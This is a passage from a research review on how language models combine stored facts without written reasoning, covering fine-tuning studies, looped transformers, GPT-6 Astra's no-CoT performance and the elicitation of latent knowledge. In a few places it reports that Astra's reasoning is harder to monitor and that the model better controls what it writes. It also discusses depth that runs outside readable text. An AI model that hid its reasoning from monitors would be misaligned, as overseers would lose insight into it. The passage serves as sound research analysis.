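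Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested both versions in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, using 20 invented people, 20 real cities and OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. When the new fact was the first step, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and had to name the language spoken in his city. When the new fact was the second step, it learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and had to name the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple.

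The model's score is the rank it gave the right answer among the 20 possible ones, where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 9.5. After fine-tuning on only the single facts, the model scored 0.00 on the questions about languages and 1.80 on those about mayors.

The model could therefore use a new fact as the second of two combined facts without having practised it in that position, which the small transformers trained from scratch could not do. This supports the explanation that models can combine real facts because they are familiar with the bridge entity. Practice may still play a role, since pretraining text had probably given the model experience with other mayors. Ranking 20 options is also an easier test than answering freely.

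Feng and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. They distinguish three kinds of component, which together form what they call an extractive structure. *Informative* components store the new fact in weights that changed during fine-tuning. *Upstream* components turn the prompt into a state that retrieves the fact. *Downstream* components turn the retrieved fact into an answer. In the example about languages, upstream components represent John Doe, informative ones supply Tokyo, and downstream ones map Tokyo to Japanese.

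A component here is a feed-forward layer or an attention head at a particular layer and token. To decide whether a component C is informative, one gives the original model the fine-tuned weights of that component alone and measures the improvement:

I(C) = R(with C's new weights) − R(with all the old weights)

R is the log-probability of the right answer. For downstream components, the test keeps component C's old weights but feeds it the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model. For upstream components, the test measures whether disabling C lowers R more once the later layers have their new weights. Feng and colleagues approximated these scores because running every intervention separately would take too long.

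The scores matched the two-step sequence that Biran and colleagues described. When the new fact came first, the informative components were mostly lower and middle feed-forward layers, at the person's name. When it came second, they were mostly in the upper layers, at the last token. Some attention heads in the upper layers also stored part of the new information. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* likewise finds two routes for recalling fine-tuned facts, one at the entity's name and one at the last token. Sometimes a model needs both, but in other cases either is enough.

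Feng and colleagues checked the scores by repeating the fine-tuning with some layers frozen, so that the model had to store the facts in the other layers. The table gives the average rank of the right answer, where lower is better.

| Layers frozen | Single fact: a person's city | Single fact: a city's mayor | Two-hop: language of the person's city | Two-hop: mayor of the landmark's city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
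| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.20 | 9.10 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

As long as some layers could change, the model recalled the single facts perfectly. Testing only this recall would have shown no difference between the models in the first three rows, even though they differed in what they could do with the facts they had learned.

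Forcing the facts about mayors into the last eight layers even improved the two-hop score, from 1.80 to 0.50. Balesni and colleagues found no benefit from a similar intervention, but their bridge entities were invented people, while the mayor experiment used real cities such as Tokyo. The two results would be consistent if layer order matters only once the model can recognise the bridge entity. This is an inference from experiments that used different models and scoring, and none of them varied both layer order and whether the model could recognise the bridge entity.

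Ordinary fine-tuning seems to store facts throughout the network. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned every layer and then restored the last eight to their old weights, the model still recalled the facts about mayors almost perfectly (a score of 0.10, where lower is better), but its score on the landmark questions worsened from 1.80 to 6.30. The upper layers had therefore held a copy of the facts that was hardly necessary for answering single-hop questions.

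### Why the order of training matters

Fine-tuning can only use downstream components that pretraining has already produced. Feng and colleagues propose that a model develops them when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. Suppose it has stored that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the statement that people in his city speak Japanese. It can memorise the statement, or it can learn to derive the language from Tokyo, which will also help with other people who live there. If the statement about the language comes first, the model has no stored fact to start from and can only memorise.

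This predicts that a model should learn to draw a new kind of inference if the facts come before their consequences in training, but not if they come after. To test it, the researchers invented a rule that no model could have seen. They assigned an animal to each of the 20 cities and made up two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained the models on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, then on only the "dax" sentences for 20 new people, and tested whether the models could supply the new people's animals.

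OLMo-7B learned the training sentences whatever their order. It did much better on the new people when the facts came first, or were mixed with the consequences, than when the consequences came first. Even then it improved a little, and in some runs with other models the order made little difference. Feng and colleagues conclude that some other mechanism must also contribute.

In a further test, they tried to move the learned skill from one model to another. They trained a model on the facts and then on the consequences, and recorded how its weights changed in the second stage. They then added this change to a copy of the model that had learned facts giving the same people different cities. The copy should give the original animals if the change contained only memorised sentences, but the animals that matched its own facts if the change contained the step from city to animal.

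The average rank of the matching animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the researchers instead added the change from a model trained only on the consequences, as a control, the rank improved only to 8.38. The successful transfer also made the original animals more likely, with an average rank of 3.30, so the model had also partly memorised the sentences.

The new people were linked to the same 20 cities as the old ones, so the step from Tokyo to "tiger" had come up several times in training. This matches the easier case in the small transformers, where only the first fact is unpractised. In Balesni and colleagues' test with invented couples, every question needed a second step that no training chain had contained, which may be another reason their 450 practice pairs didn't help.

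### Edited facts and their consequences

Knowledge editing replaces a fact in a model, instead of adding one, by changing some of the model's weights. For instance, an edit might make the model name a company's new chief executive. Other answers should then change too, such as who runs the company that makes a certain games console. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects.

Language models edited to state a new fact often fail to apply its consequences. Zhong and colleagues built the MQuAKE questions in 2023 to test for this, and found that models edited with the methods of the time could usually state the new fact but did very badly on multi-hop questions that depended on it. Cohen and colleagues tested a broader set of consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024) and reached a similar conclusion.

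The freezing experiments are further evidence that editing only the lower layers may not help when the new fact is the second hop of a question. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend editing facts throughout the network. They base this on experiments with new facts, which had no earlier version in the model. When an edit replaces a fact, the upper layers may still hold the old version, and the model might then answer a two-hop question with, for example, the former chief executive.

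### Whether more varied text helps

The evidence that varied text helps is strongest for single facts. In an earlier part of their work on invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model until it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people. Its accuracy on questions about the other half was close to zero, even though it had seen each person's biography 1,350 times, and none of the fine-tuning settings they tried helped. When the pretraining text described each person in several ways, the fine-tuned model could answer questions about the other half too.

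The fine-tuning examples also need variety. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves, for a very simple model, that fine-tuning can make stored facts available without repeating each one if the examples cover enough of the ways the pretraining data expressed the relations. If the examples cover too few, the model may still store the facts in its weights but be unable to retrieve them for the new kind of question.

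These results are about stating a fact, which Balesni and colleagues' models could already do. Balesni and colleagues worded each fact in 30 ways, but always put Hay in the same two relationships. If the input–output hypothesis is right, more wordings won't help much, but documents that mention Hay in many other facts, as subject and as object, might. None of these experiments tests that directly.

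Synthetic text can also be used to teach models to combine facts. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about fictional worlds generated by simple rules, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. The models then did significantly better on established sets of real multi-hop questions, though the fictional data did not contain the answers. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to combine knowledge. This is encouraging for practical use, but it is evidence of latent reasoning only if the models recalled the facts from their weights and answered without writing out their steps.

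### Fine-tuning as a test of hidden ability

Researchers often test whether a model has a hidden ability by fine-tuning it on examples of the task. If it then succeeds on new cases, they infer that most of the ability was already there. Fine-tuning on Balesni and colleagues' 450 practice pairs amounted to such a test, but it didn't reveal the ability that Llama 3 8B showed when one of the facts was real.

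A failed test can also result from poorly chosen settings. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, OLMo-7B learned the new facts equally well at two learning rates, one about three times the other, but it was much worse at drawing consequences from them at the higher rate. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B each needed different settings and showed weaker effects. A researcher who used one learning rate and checked only that the model had learned the facts might easily have missed its ability to draw consequences from them.

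Fine-tuning can even make stored facts harder to retrieve. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that models fine-tuned to answer questions about little-known facts were less accurate afterwards than models fine-tuned on well-known ones, although pretraining had included both. When a model has stored facts about a person only weakly, fine-tuning on questions about that person can teach it to ignore the name and give a plausible generic answer. It may then do the same for people whose facts it stored well.

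Real facts are not all equally useful either. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by building new relations on ones that models already knew. They paired every place with an animal chosen at random for its continent, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, and fine-tuned models on some of these pairs without mentioning the continents. A model that learned "crab" for Paris should then also give "crab" for Munich if it can use its knowledge that both are in Europe.

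This experiment covered 70 relations and eleven open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned all of its training examples, but performance on new places or people varied greatly between relations. The best predictor of that performance was how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. Within each model, probe accuracy and performance had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92, which fell to 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how many examples and possible answers there were, and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text.

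Mehri and Schütze call facts that support such learning "active" and the rest "inert". The high correlation is partly unsurprising, because the probe and the fine-tuned model both learn to sort places into groups from the same examples, so a grouping that is easy for one is likely to be easy for the other. But the comparison with recall still holds, since a model may state two kinds of fact equally well and be able to use only one of them in such learning.

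Tests that use only invented facts probably understate what a model can do with facts from pretraining. A fairer test would link invented people to real entities, put the new fact first in some questions and second in others, and try several learning rates before attributing a failure to the model. Even then, a model's score on questions about programming languages would not predict its score on questions about years or mayors.

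## What larger models and repeated layers change

Recent large models are much better than the models in the early experiments at combining facts without writing out the intermediate steps. The clearest measurements come from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published in January 2026. One of its questions asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (radon).

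### Two, three and four real facts

These questions link well-known facts that ordinary text rarely connects, so shortcuts are unlikely. A blind guess among the 118 elements would also rarely be right. A three-fact question adds another step, for example by asking for a fact about the element instead of its name.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
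| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model scored at or near chance.

The scores fall faster with each added fact than they would if every step were equally hard. If a model completed each step with the same probability p, its probability of correctly answering a question with n facts would be pⁿ. Gemini's 60% on two facts implies that p is about 77%, which predicts 46% on three facts and 36% on four. It scored 34% on three and close to chance on four. By the same calculation, Opus 4 should have scored 17% on three facts, but it scored 7%. Later steps therefore seem harder than earlier ones, as expected if the models were running out of layers. However, longer questions may also be harder to interpret, and the added facts may be less well known.

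Gemini's scores are the least certain. The model has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it with a workaround. The workaround may have lowered the scores, and any hidden reasoning it failed to suppress would have raised them.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, opened a market on the prediction site Manifold about whether a large language model would be able to combine facts in this way. It was due to resolve at the end of 2025. When Rohan Subramani tested a newer model on similar questions in September 2026, the market was still unresolved, and traders put the probability at 68%. He didn't remember any compelling evidence that a model had met the market's terms by the deadline. Greenblatt's results show that models could answer many two-fact questions by then, but they don't settle the bet.

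### Extra tokens that carry no information

The stronger models in Greenblatt's test did better when he added filler tokens to the prompt, such as a count up from 1, which carry no information about the answer. Repeating the question also helped.

Each added token has its own hidden state at every layer, so the network can do more work in parallel before it answers. Repeating the question may also help because the model can use the whole first copy while processing the start of the second. But neither method adds layers or lets a lower layer use a result from a higher one. The improvement therefore suggests that layer order is only one of the limits on these models.

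Filler tokens can help on some tasks and hurt on others. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026. Counting to 500 in the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77.1% to about 89.5%. Counting to 10 lowered its score on a set of numerical questions about scheming by about 14 percentage points.

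### How much a model can do without writing

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on a wider range of problems than chains of facts. The 43 benchmarks included mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. They used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in text before answering.

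They measured difficulty by how long a person would need for each question with a calculator, pencil and paper. One can write the curve they fitted to each model's results as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, k controls how quickly success falls as questions get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

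Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that another model, o3-mini, needed to answer correctly. By that measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens and the doubling time was 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days. Models that can write out their reasoning have improved about twice as fast, with a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which accounts for most of the progress since GPT-4.

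Ward and colleagues had measured human times for some benchmarks and ran small trials with people for others, but they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest. Some questions also test recall, so the horizon does not measure reasoning alone. A three-minute horizon also does not mean that a model can combine any facts that a person could combine in three minutes. Subramani thinks that people who knew the relevant facts could answer his chain questions in under two minutes, yet even Astra failed some of them.

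### A second run through the same layers

A larger model has more room for facts and more chances to store them in several layers. A looped transformer instead sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once in a forward pass. Sebastian Raschka (2026) gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs them through its 22 layers twice. The model does about as much computation as one with 44 layers, but it stores only 22 layers of weights.

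If a model identifies John Lennon only after the layer that stores his marriage to Yoko Ono, looping runs that layer again with an input that can already represent Lennon. Back-patching produces a similar effect manually. Looping also allowed the small 8-layer model to learn to use unpractised facts as a second step.

The earlier calculation with randomly placed facts shows how much repeating the layers could help. Assume again that each fact is stored once, at a random depth, and that the model must look the facts up in order. It needs another run through the layers whenever the next fact lies below the previous one. Three facts can be stored in six orders from bottom to top. One order needs a single run, four need two and one needs three. The table gives the share of orders that a model could handle.

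| Facts in the chain | One run | Two runs | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| Four | 4% | 50% | 96% |
| Five | 1% | 23% | 78% |

Running the same layers a second time would let the model handle four facts as often as it handled two before. Adding separate layers would not change the first column unless the model used them to store extra copies of its facts. Larger models may well do this, so the advantage of looping over adding layers is probably smaller than this comparison suggests.

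The calculation also assumes that the lower layers can recognise a bridge entity when its hidden state is fed back from the top layer. They may not if that state differs from the one the entity's written name produces.

### What looped research models can do

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, researchers trained looped models from scratch and found that the models learned to combine stored facts in new ways, through three stages of grokking. The models could also answer questions with more steps than any in their training data if the researchers ran more loops at test time. Performance still suffered on the most complex questions, a limit the paper calls latent overthinking.

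*DiscoLoop* (2026) notes that plain looped transformers can still fail to combine facts, even though they can query the same stored facts on every loop. It proposes looping the embeddings of discrete tokens as well as the continuous hidden states. This design reached almost perfect accuracy on artificial multi-hop tasks with far fewer training steps. The result fits the idea that the lower layers need a bridge entity in a form they can use, since they normally receive words as embeddings.

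These models learned from artificial data, whereas Ouro, a family of looped language models from ByteDance, is closer to ordinary practice. One version runs its 48 layers four times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) concludes that looping makes the models better at manipulating what they know without increasing how much they can store. The evidence comes from multi-hop questions and an artificial task that relies more on reasoning. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, extra loops also helped much more in subjects that require reasoning than in subjects that mostly require knowledge.

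Raschka describes a similar result from *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper that tested memory and reasoning separately. With the number of parameters fixed, looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its answers to multi-step mathematics problems. So a looped model can fail a single-hop question as easily as an ordinary model of the same size, but it should do better when it has to reason with the facts it has stored.

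Other designs send information from upper layers to lower ones without repeating the whole network for each token. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that processes a question a few tokens at a time. After each chunk, a small added module reads the hidden states near the top of the network and generates a short thought in words if one is needed. A second module compresses the thought into vectors and adds them to the next chunk near the bottom of the network. The model can therefore identify a bridge entity partway through the question and use it in almost every layer while processing the rest of the question.

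Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on two-hop questions in several ways. In one version of the test, the fine-tuning data included the facts needed to answer the questions. In the other, they kept only questions about facts already stored in the model.

| Method | Facts in the fine-tuning data | Facts already known |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 33.5% | 31.9% |
| Written chain of thought | 54.8% | 43.1% |
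| Thinking States | 54.9% | 43.1% |
| Coconut | 33.7% | 32.6% |

Thinking States matched written chain of thought and was about 20% faster. In a separate test on mathematics problems, accuracy rose as Amos and colleagues read the thought from higher layers, and the lowest and highest settings differed by nearly 20 points. This supports the view that sending results from deep layers back to shallow ones helps.

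But Coconut also feeds hidden states back into the model, and it did hardly better than answering directly. The difference may be that Thinking States turns its intermediate results into words and learns them from labelled examples, whereas Coconut has to learn useful states without such examples. Giving a model another chance to look up a fact may therefore help little unless the model also learns what to retrieve. It is debatable whether Thinking States counts as latent reasoning, since it writes the bridge entity down, although outside the main text.

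### GPT-6 Astra on longer chains

Subramani tested two commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions. He ran 22 of the prompts 20 times and the other two 50 times, for 540 samples per model. He told the models to answer immediately without reasoning, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample. He had just made up many of the questions, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

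When asked for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake, Astra scored 100% and Sol 0%. When the question described Japan by its flag and asked about the grain in its national drink, Astra still scored 100% and Sol scored 5%.

Four other questions form a series. The last one in the table below starts from Belgrade. Answering it requires identifying the inventor the city's international airport is named after, counting the letters in his surname, and finding the element with that atomic number, but the model is given all this as a single question. The other three questions add earlier steps that lead to Belgrade. The number of steps is approximate because one can divide the chain in different ways.

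| Where the question starts | Steps | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Astra always completed the chain when it started from Belgrade, so it knew those facts. Its failures on the longer versions must come from the steps before Belgrade or from the difficulty of doing all the steps in one pass. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five steps when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol.

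The questions don't rule out every shortcut. Few national capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model might identify the inventor without following the river. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves about seven likely elements. A random pick among them would be right about 14% of the time, so Astra's 20% on the longest question may be little better than guessing. Shortcuts are a weaker explanation for its 100% on the physicist questions, or for its wide lead over Sol, which could have used the same shortcuts. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped steps in some cases but thinks it unlikely for most of the questions.

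Astra never did worse than Sol on any of the 24 prompts, but each model failed all 20 of its attempts to decode a message in an invented cipher. The study is informal and small. It covers two models and one person's questions, and repeated tries at the same question are weak evidence of how the models would do on others. Subramani himself suggests that someone add error bars and more models. As of early October 2026, no one appears to have replicated the test.

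### Astra on the wider set of tasks

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested Astra on 37 of the benchmarks that Ward and colleagues had used. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them and scored 19.5 points higher on average across all 37. On N-hop lookup, in which a model follows a chain of links, accuracy rose from 63% to 100%, even on chains of ten links. This seems to conflict with Subramani's estimate of four or five links, unless the prompt supplies the links, as the word "lookup" suggests. Models are much better at combining facts from a prompt than facts from memory.

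Astra did so well that the time horizon lost much of its meaning. It scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the fitted curve became almost flat. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, but the curve's steepness k was only 0.276. At that steepness, making a task four times longer would lower the success rate only from 50% to about 41%, so small changes in the results can move the horizon by hours.

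To get a more reasonable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had almost solved gave 9 minutes. Their own best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

One reader objected that the assumption largely determines the result. Astra's success falls so slowly with task length that it might succeed on some tasks that take people several hours. The objection is fair, and the estimate shouldn't be given much weight. But if the guess of 15 to 40 minutes is right, the horizon has grown by a factor of 5 to 13 since GPT-5.5, which would have taken 2.4 to 3.8 years at one doubling every 373 days.

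### What is known about Astra's architecture

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth, another name for looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) repeated the claim in Fortune. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited looping to keep the model's written reasoning legible, which would confirm that Astra uses it.

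Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was less direct. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This doesn't mention looping, and Raschka points out that it could also describe a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He considers the report unconfirmed but very likely true. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning and does not mention repeated layers.

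A factor of two may be more important than it sounds. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes measuring the longest chain of operations that a model can perform without passing through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, this is roughly

depth = layers × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

where d is the length of a hidden state and n is the number of tokens in the text, with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 80 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. Doubling the length of its hidden states would raise this by less than 5%, whereas running all its layers twice would double it. Ordinary models have become deeper so slowly that, by Redwood's reckoning, doubling the depth through looping would be equivalent to years of growth.

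A looped transformer can still write a chain of thought, and looping just gives it more computation before each token. Some of the concern about looping comes from misunderstanding this, as when Kahn writes that the only natural language a looped transformer produces is its final answer. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. Pachocki attributes the wider decline in monitorability to causes other than changes in architecture.

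### Repeated layers or general ability

Subramani suspects that looping explains much of Astra's improvement. Even if the total depth stays within a factor of two, a looped model gets several chances to reach facts in its early layers, and it can send back a whole hidden state instead of a single written token. The calculation with randomly placed facts somewhat supports this. One run handled two facts half the time and two runs handled four, which is close to Subramani's estimates for Sol and Astra. The match may well be a coincidence, since facts are not placed at random and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra repeats its layers, or how many times.

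According to Subramani, OpenAI says instead that Astra is simply more intelligent. He objects that this isn't an explanation, because some specific mechanism must let the model retrieve and use more facts before it answers. The objection is reasonable, but better training could supply such a mechanism without any loops. If a model stores its facts in more layers, the next fact it needs will more often be in a layer it hasn't run yet. Better training may also make each retrieval more reliable. If every step had the same chance of success, raising that chance from 75% to 87% would double the length of chain that a model completes half the time, from about 2.4 steps to 5.

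Earlier progress also shows that looping isn't the only way to improve. Accuracy on Greenblatt's two-fact questions rose from 9.7% with GPT-4 to 60% with Gemini 3 Pro, and there is no public evidence that either model used loops. Raschka credits Astra's performance mainly to better training methods and data. Looping and better training could both have contributed, but comparing Astra with Sol can't separate their effects because the two models probably differ in much more than their layers.

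OpenAI could settle the question by training two versions of a model on the same data, one with loops and one without. Outsiders could compare how well each model uses the same facts in the first and second steps of a question. An ordinary transformer should be able to use some facts in the first step but not the second, because they are stored in layers too early for the second step. Looping should shrink that difference. If Astra failed on the same second-step facts as Sol, only less often, general improvement would be the better explanation.

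## Does stored knowledge amount to ability waiting to be elicited?

Many failures to reverse or combine facts occur in models that have stored every fact they need. Storing the facts does not by itself show that a model already has the ability to reverse or combine them and needs only the right prompt or a little more training. Elicitation means bringing out ability that a model already has, and a capability overhang is a large amount of such ability that has not yet been brought out.

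### The argument for an overhang

A post on the forum LessWrong, *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad*, argues that today's best models have many untapped abilities. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew about most of the abilities that people have since found in it, and companies now spend more effort on building the next model than on studying the current one. If so, safety rules that take effect when a model shows a dangerous ability may take effect too late. *The Elicitation Game* supports the historical point, noting that people have often brought out hidden abilities, sometimes long after a model's release. (The term has another sense. In OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), the overhang is the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people get from them.)

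Commenters on the post dispute the size of the overhang. One, writing when GPT-5 was among the newest models, argued that reinforcement learning had already brought out much of what was easy to reach, and guessed that using far more computation on each answer might be equivalent to 6 to 12 months of progress. Another had watched models fail on difficult bugs and unfamiliar code, and blamed the models' intelligence rather than the prompts. The commenter added that a detailed prompt written for a single task does part of the work the model is supposed to do.

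It is hard to say whether a model "has" an ability such as fixing bugs. Facts allow a better test, because researchers can check which ones a model has stored. Applied to facts, the argument has three premises:

1. If researchers can decode a fact from a model, the model has that fact.
2. It is cheap to bring out what a model has.
3. If one can bring out single facts, one can also bring out what follows from them.

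If all three premises are true, decodable knowledge predicts what a model will be able to do with better elicitation. People rarely state the premises together. Calderon and colleagues come close to stating the first two when they suggest that future gains in accuracy may depend less on scale than on better use of what models already store. But their evidence concerns single facts, so extending it to new inferences requires the third premise.

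There is some general evidence that a small change to a model can be enough to elicit an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can produce up to half of the improvement that a pretrained model gets from fine-tuning. A change that small can hardly add much new knowledge. But this doesn't show that every stored fact is as easy to elicit.

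### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. They pair every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one, and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

The scores can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives each answer, or from a linear probe that uses the model's hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the output.

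One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but a BMW engine has the same name, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones formed eight correct-incorrect pairs. The output probabilities ranked three of them correctly, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe outperformed the best output-based score by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. For about 7% of questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one when the researchers added it to the list.

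This is good evidence that a model can store more than it outputs. But the probe only scores answers supplied to it, much as a multiple-choice question lets a model select an answer that it can't generate. Information that is enough to distinguish the right answer from wrong ones may not be enough to generate it.

Choosing each model's most likely word at each step gave an average accuracy of 21.2%. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers made sure that the correct answer was on the list, but that requires already knowing the answer, so most of the 10.8-point gain was unavailable in practice.

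### Facts memorised in the wrong place

Elicitation that takes little compute can also fail when a model can recite a fact word for word. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. With one biography per person, a model could recite the biographies but averaged only 9.7% accuracy on questions about the other half. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date always came straight after the name. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, average accuracy rose to 96.6%.

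To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to predict a person's details from the hidden states at various points in the biography. When each person had one biography, a probe placed just after the name predicted the employer about 1% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy stayed near 1% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to work out the employer from the combination of birth date, university and other details, instead of linking it to the name. The model therefore cannot retrieve the employer when a question gives only the name.

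With the five shuffled biographies, the probe could predict the employer almost perfectly right after the name. Whether a fact can be decoded therefore depends on where one looks, so the first premise needs to specify the location. Decoding a fact somewhere in a passage is weak evidence that the model can use it, while decoding it from the hidden state of the entity that a question names is much stronger evidence. Mehri and Schütze's experiments support this, since a probe's accuracy before fine-tuning was the best predictor of whether a model could use a fact to learn something new.

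Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning is often too late to fix the problem, and recommend rewriting rare facts in several ways before pretraining. Mixing questions into the pretraining text also worked. A model trained this way correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people for whom it had seen only one biography. Rewriting some people's biographies also improved answers about people whose biographies were not rewritten, so a model can learn a more useful way to store facts in general. But all of these remedies change how the model first learns the facts.

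Their models were small, and internet text describes well-known people in many ways, so large commercial models probably have this problem mainly with obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues' results are consistent with that. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Page views are only a rough guide to how often, and in how many ways, the training text states a fact.

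### Stored facts that reasoning recovers

Knowing that a model has stored a fact helps predict whether elicitation will work. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that reasoning models could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This supports the first two premises better than any other result on single facts. However, even with reasoning, frontier models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

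Rewording the question made no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons. Scaling didn't remove the problem either. As the Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had failed to store fell from 85% to 23%, while the share they had stored but couldn't recall grew, reaching 33% even when they reasoned first.

It isn't obvious why reasoning should help with a question that has only one step. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models whose reasoning they could turn on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. If reasoning only helped a model choose among answers it was already likely to give, its advantage should have shrunk as they sampled more answers. It often grew instead, and for Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, reasoning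 almost doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer.

Some of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the repeated words on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition made the results on the first set worse.

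Most of the benefit came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement. But when the model made up facts during its reasoning, its final answer was also more likely to be wrong.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. The models didn't use their best reasoning for recall by default, though reinforcement learning could teach them to do better. For single facts, a sentence in the prompt or some further training can bring out a substantial amount of knowledge, but not all of it.

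### Reverse lookup by guess and check

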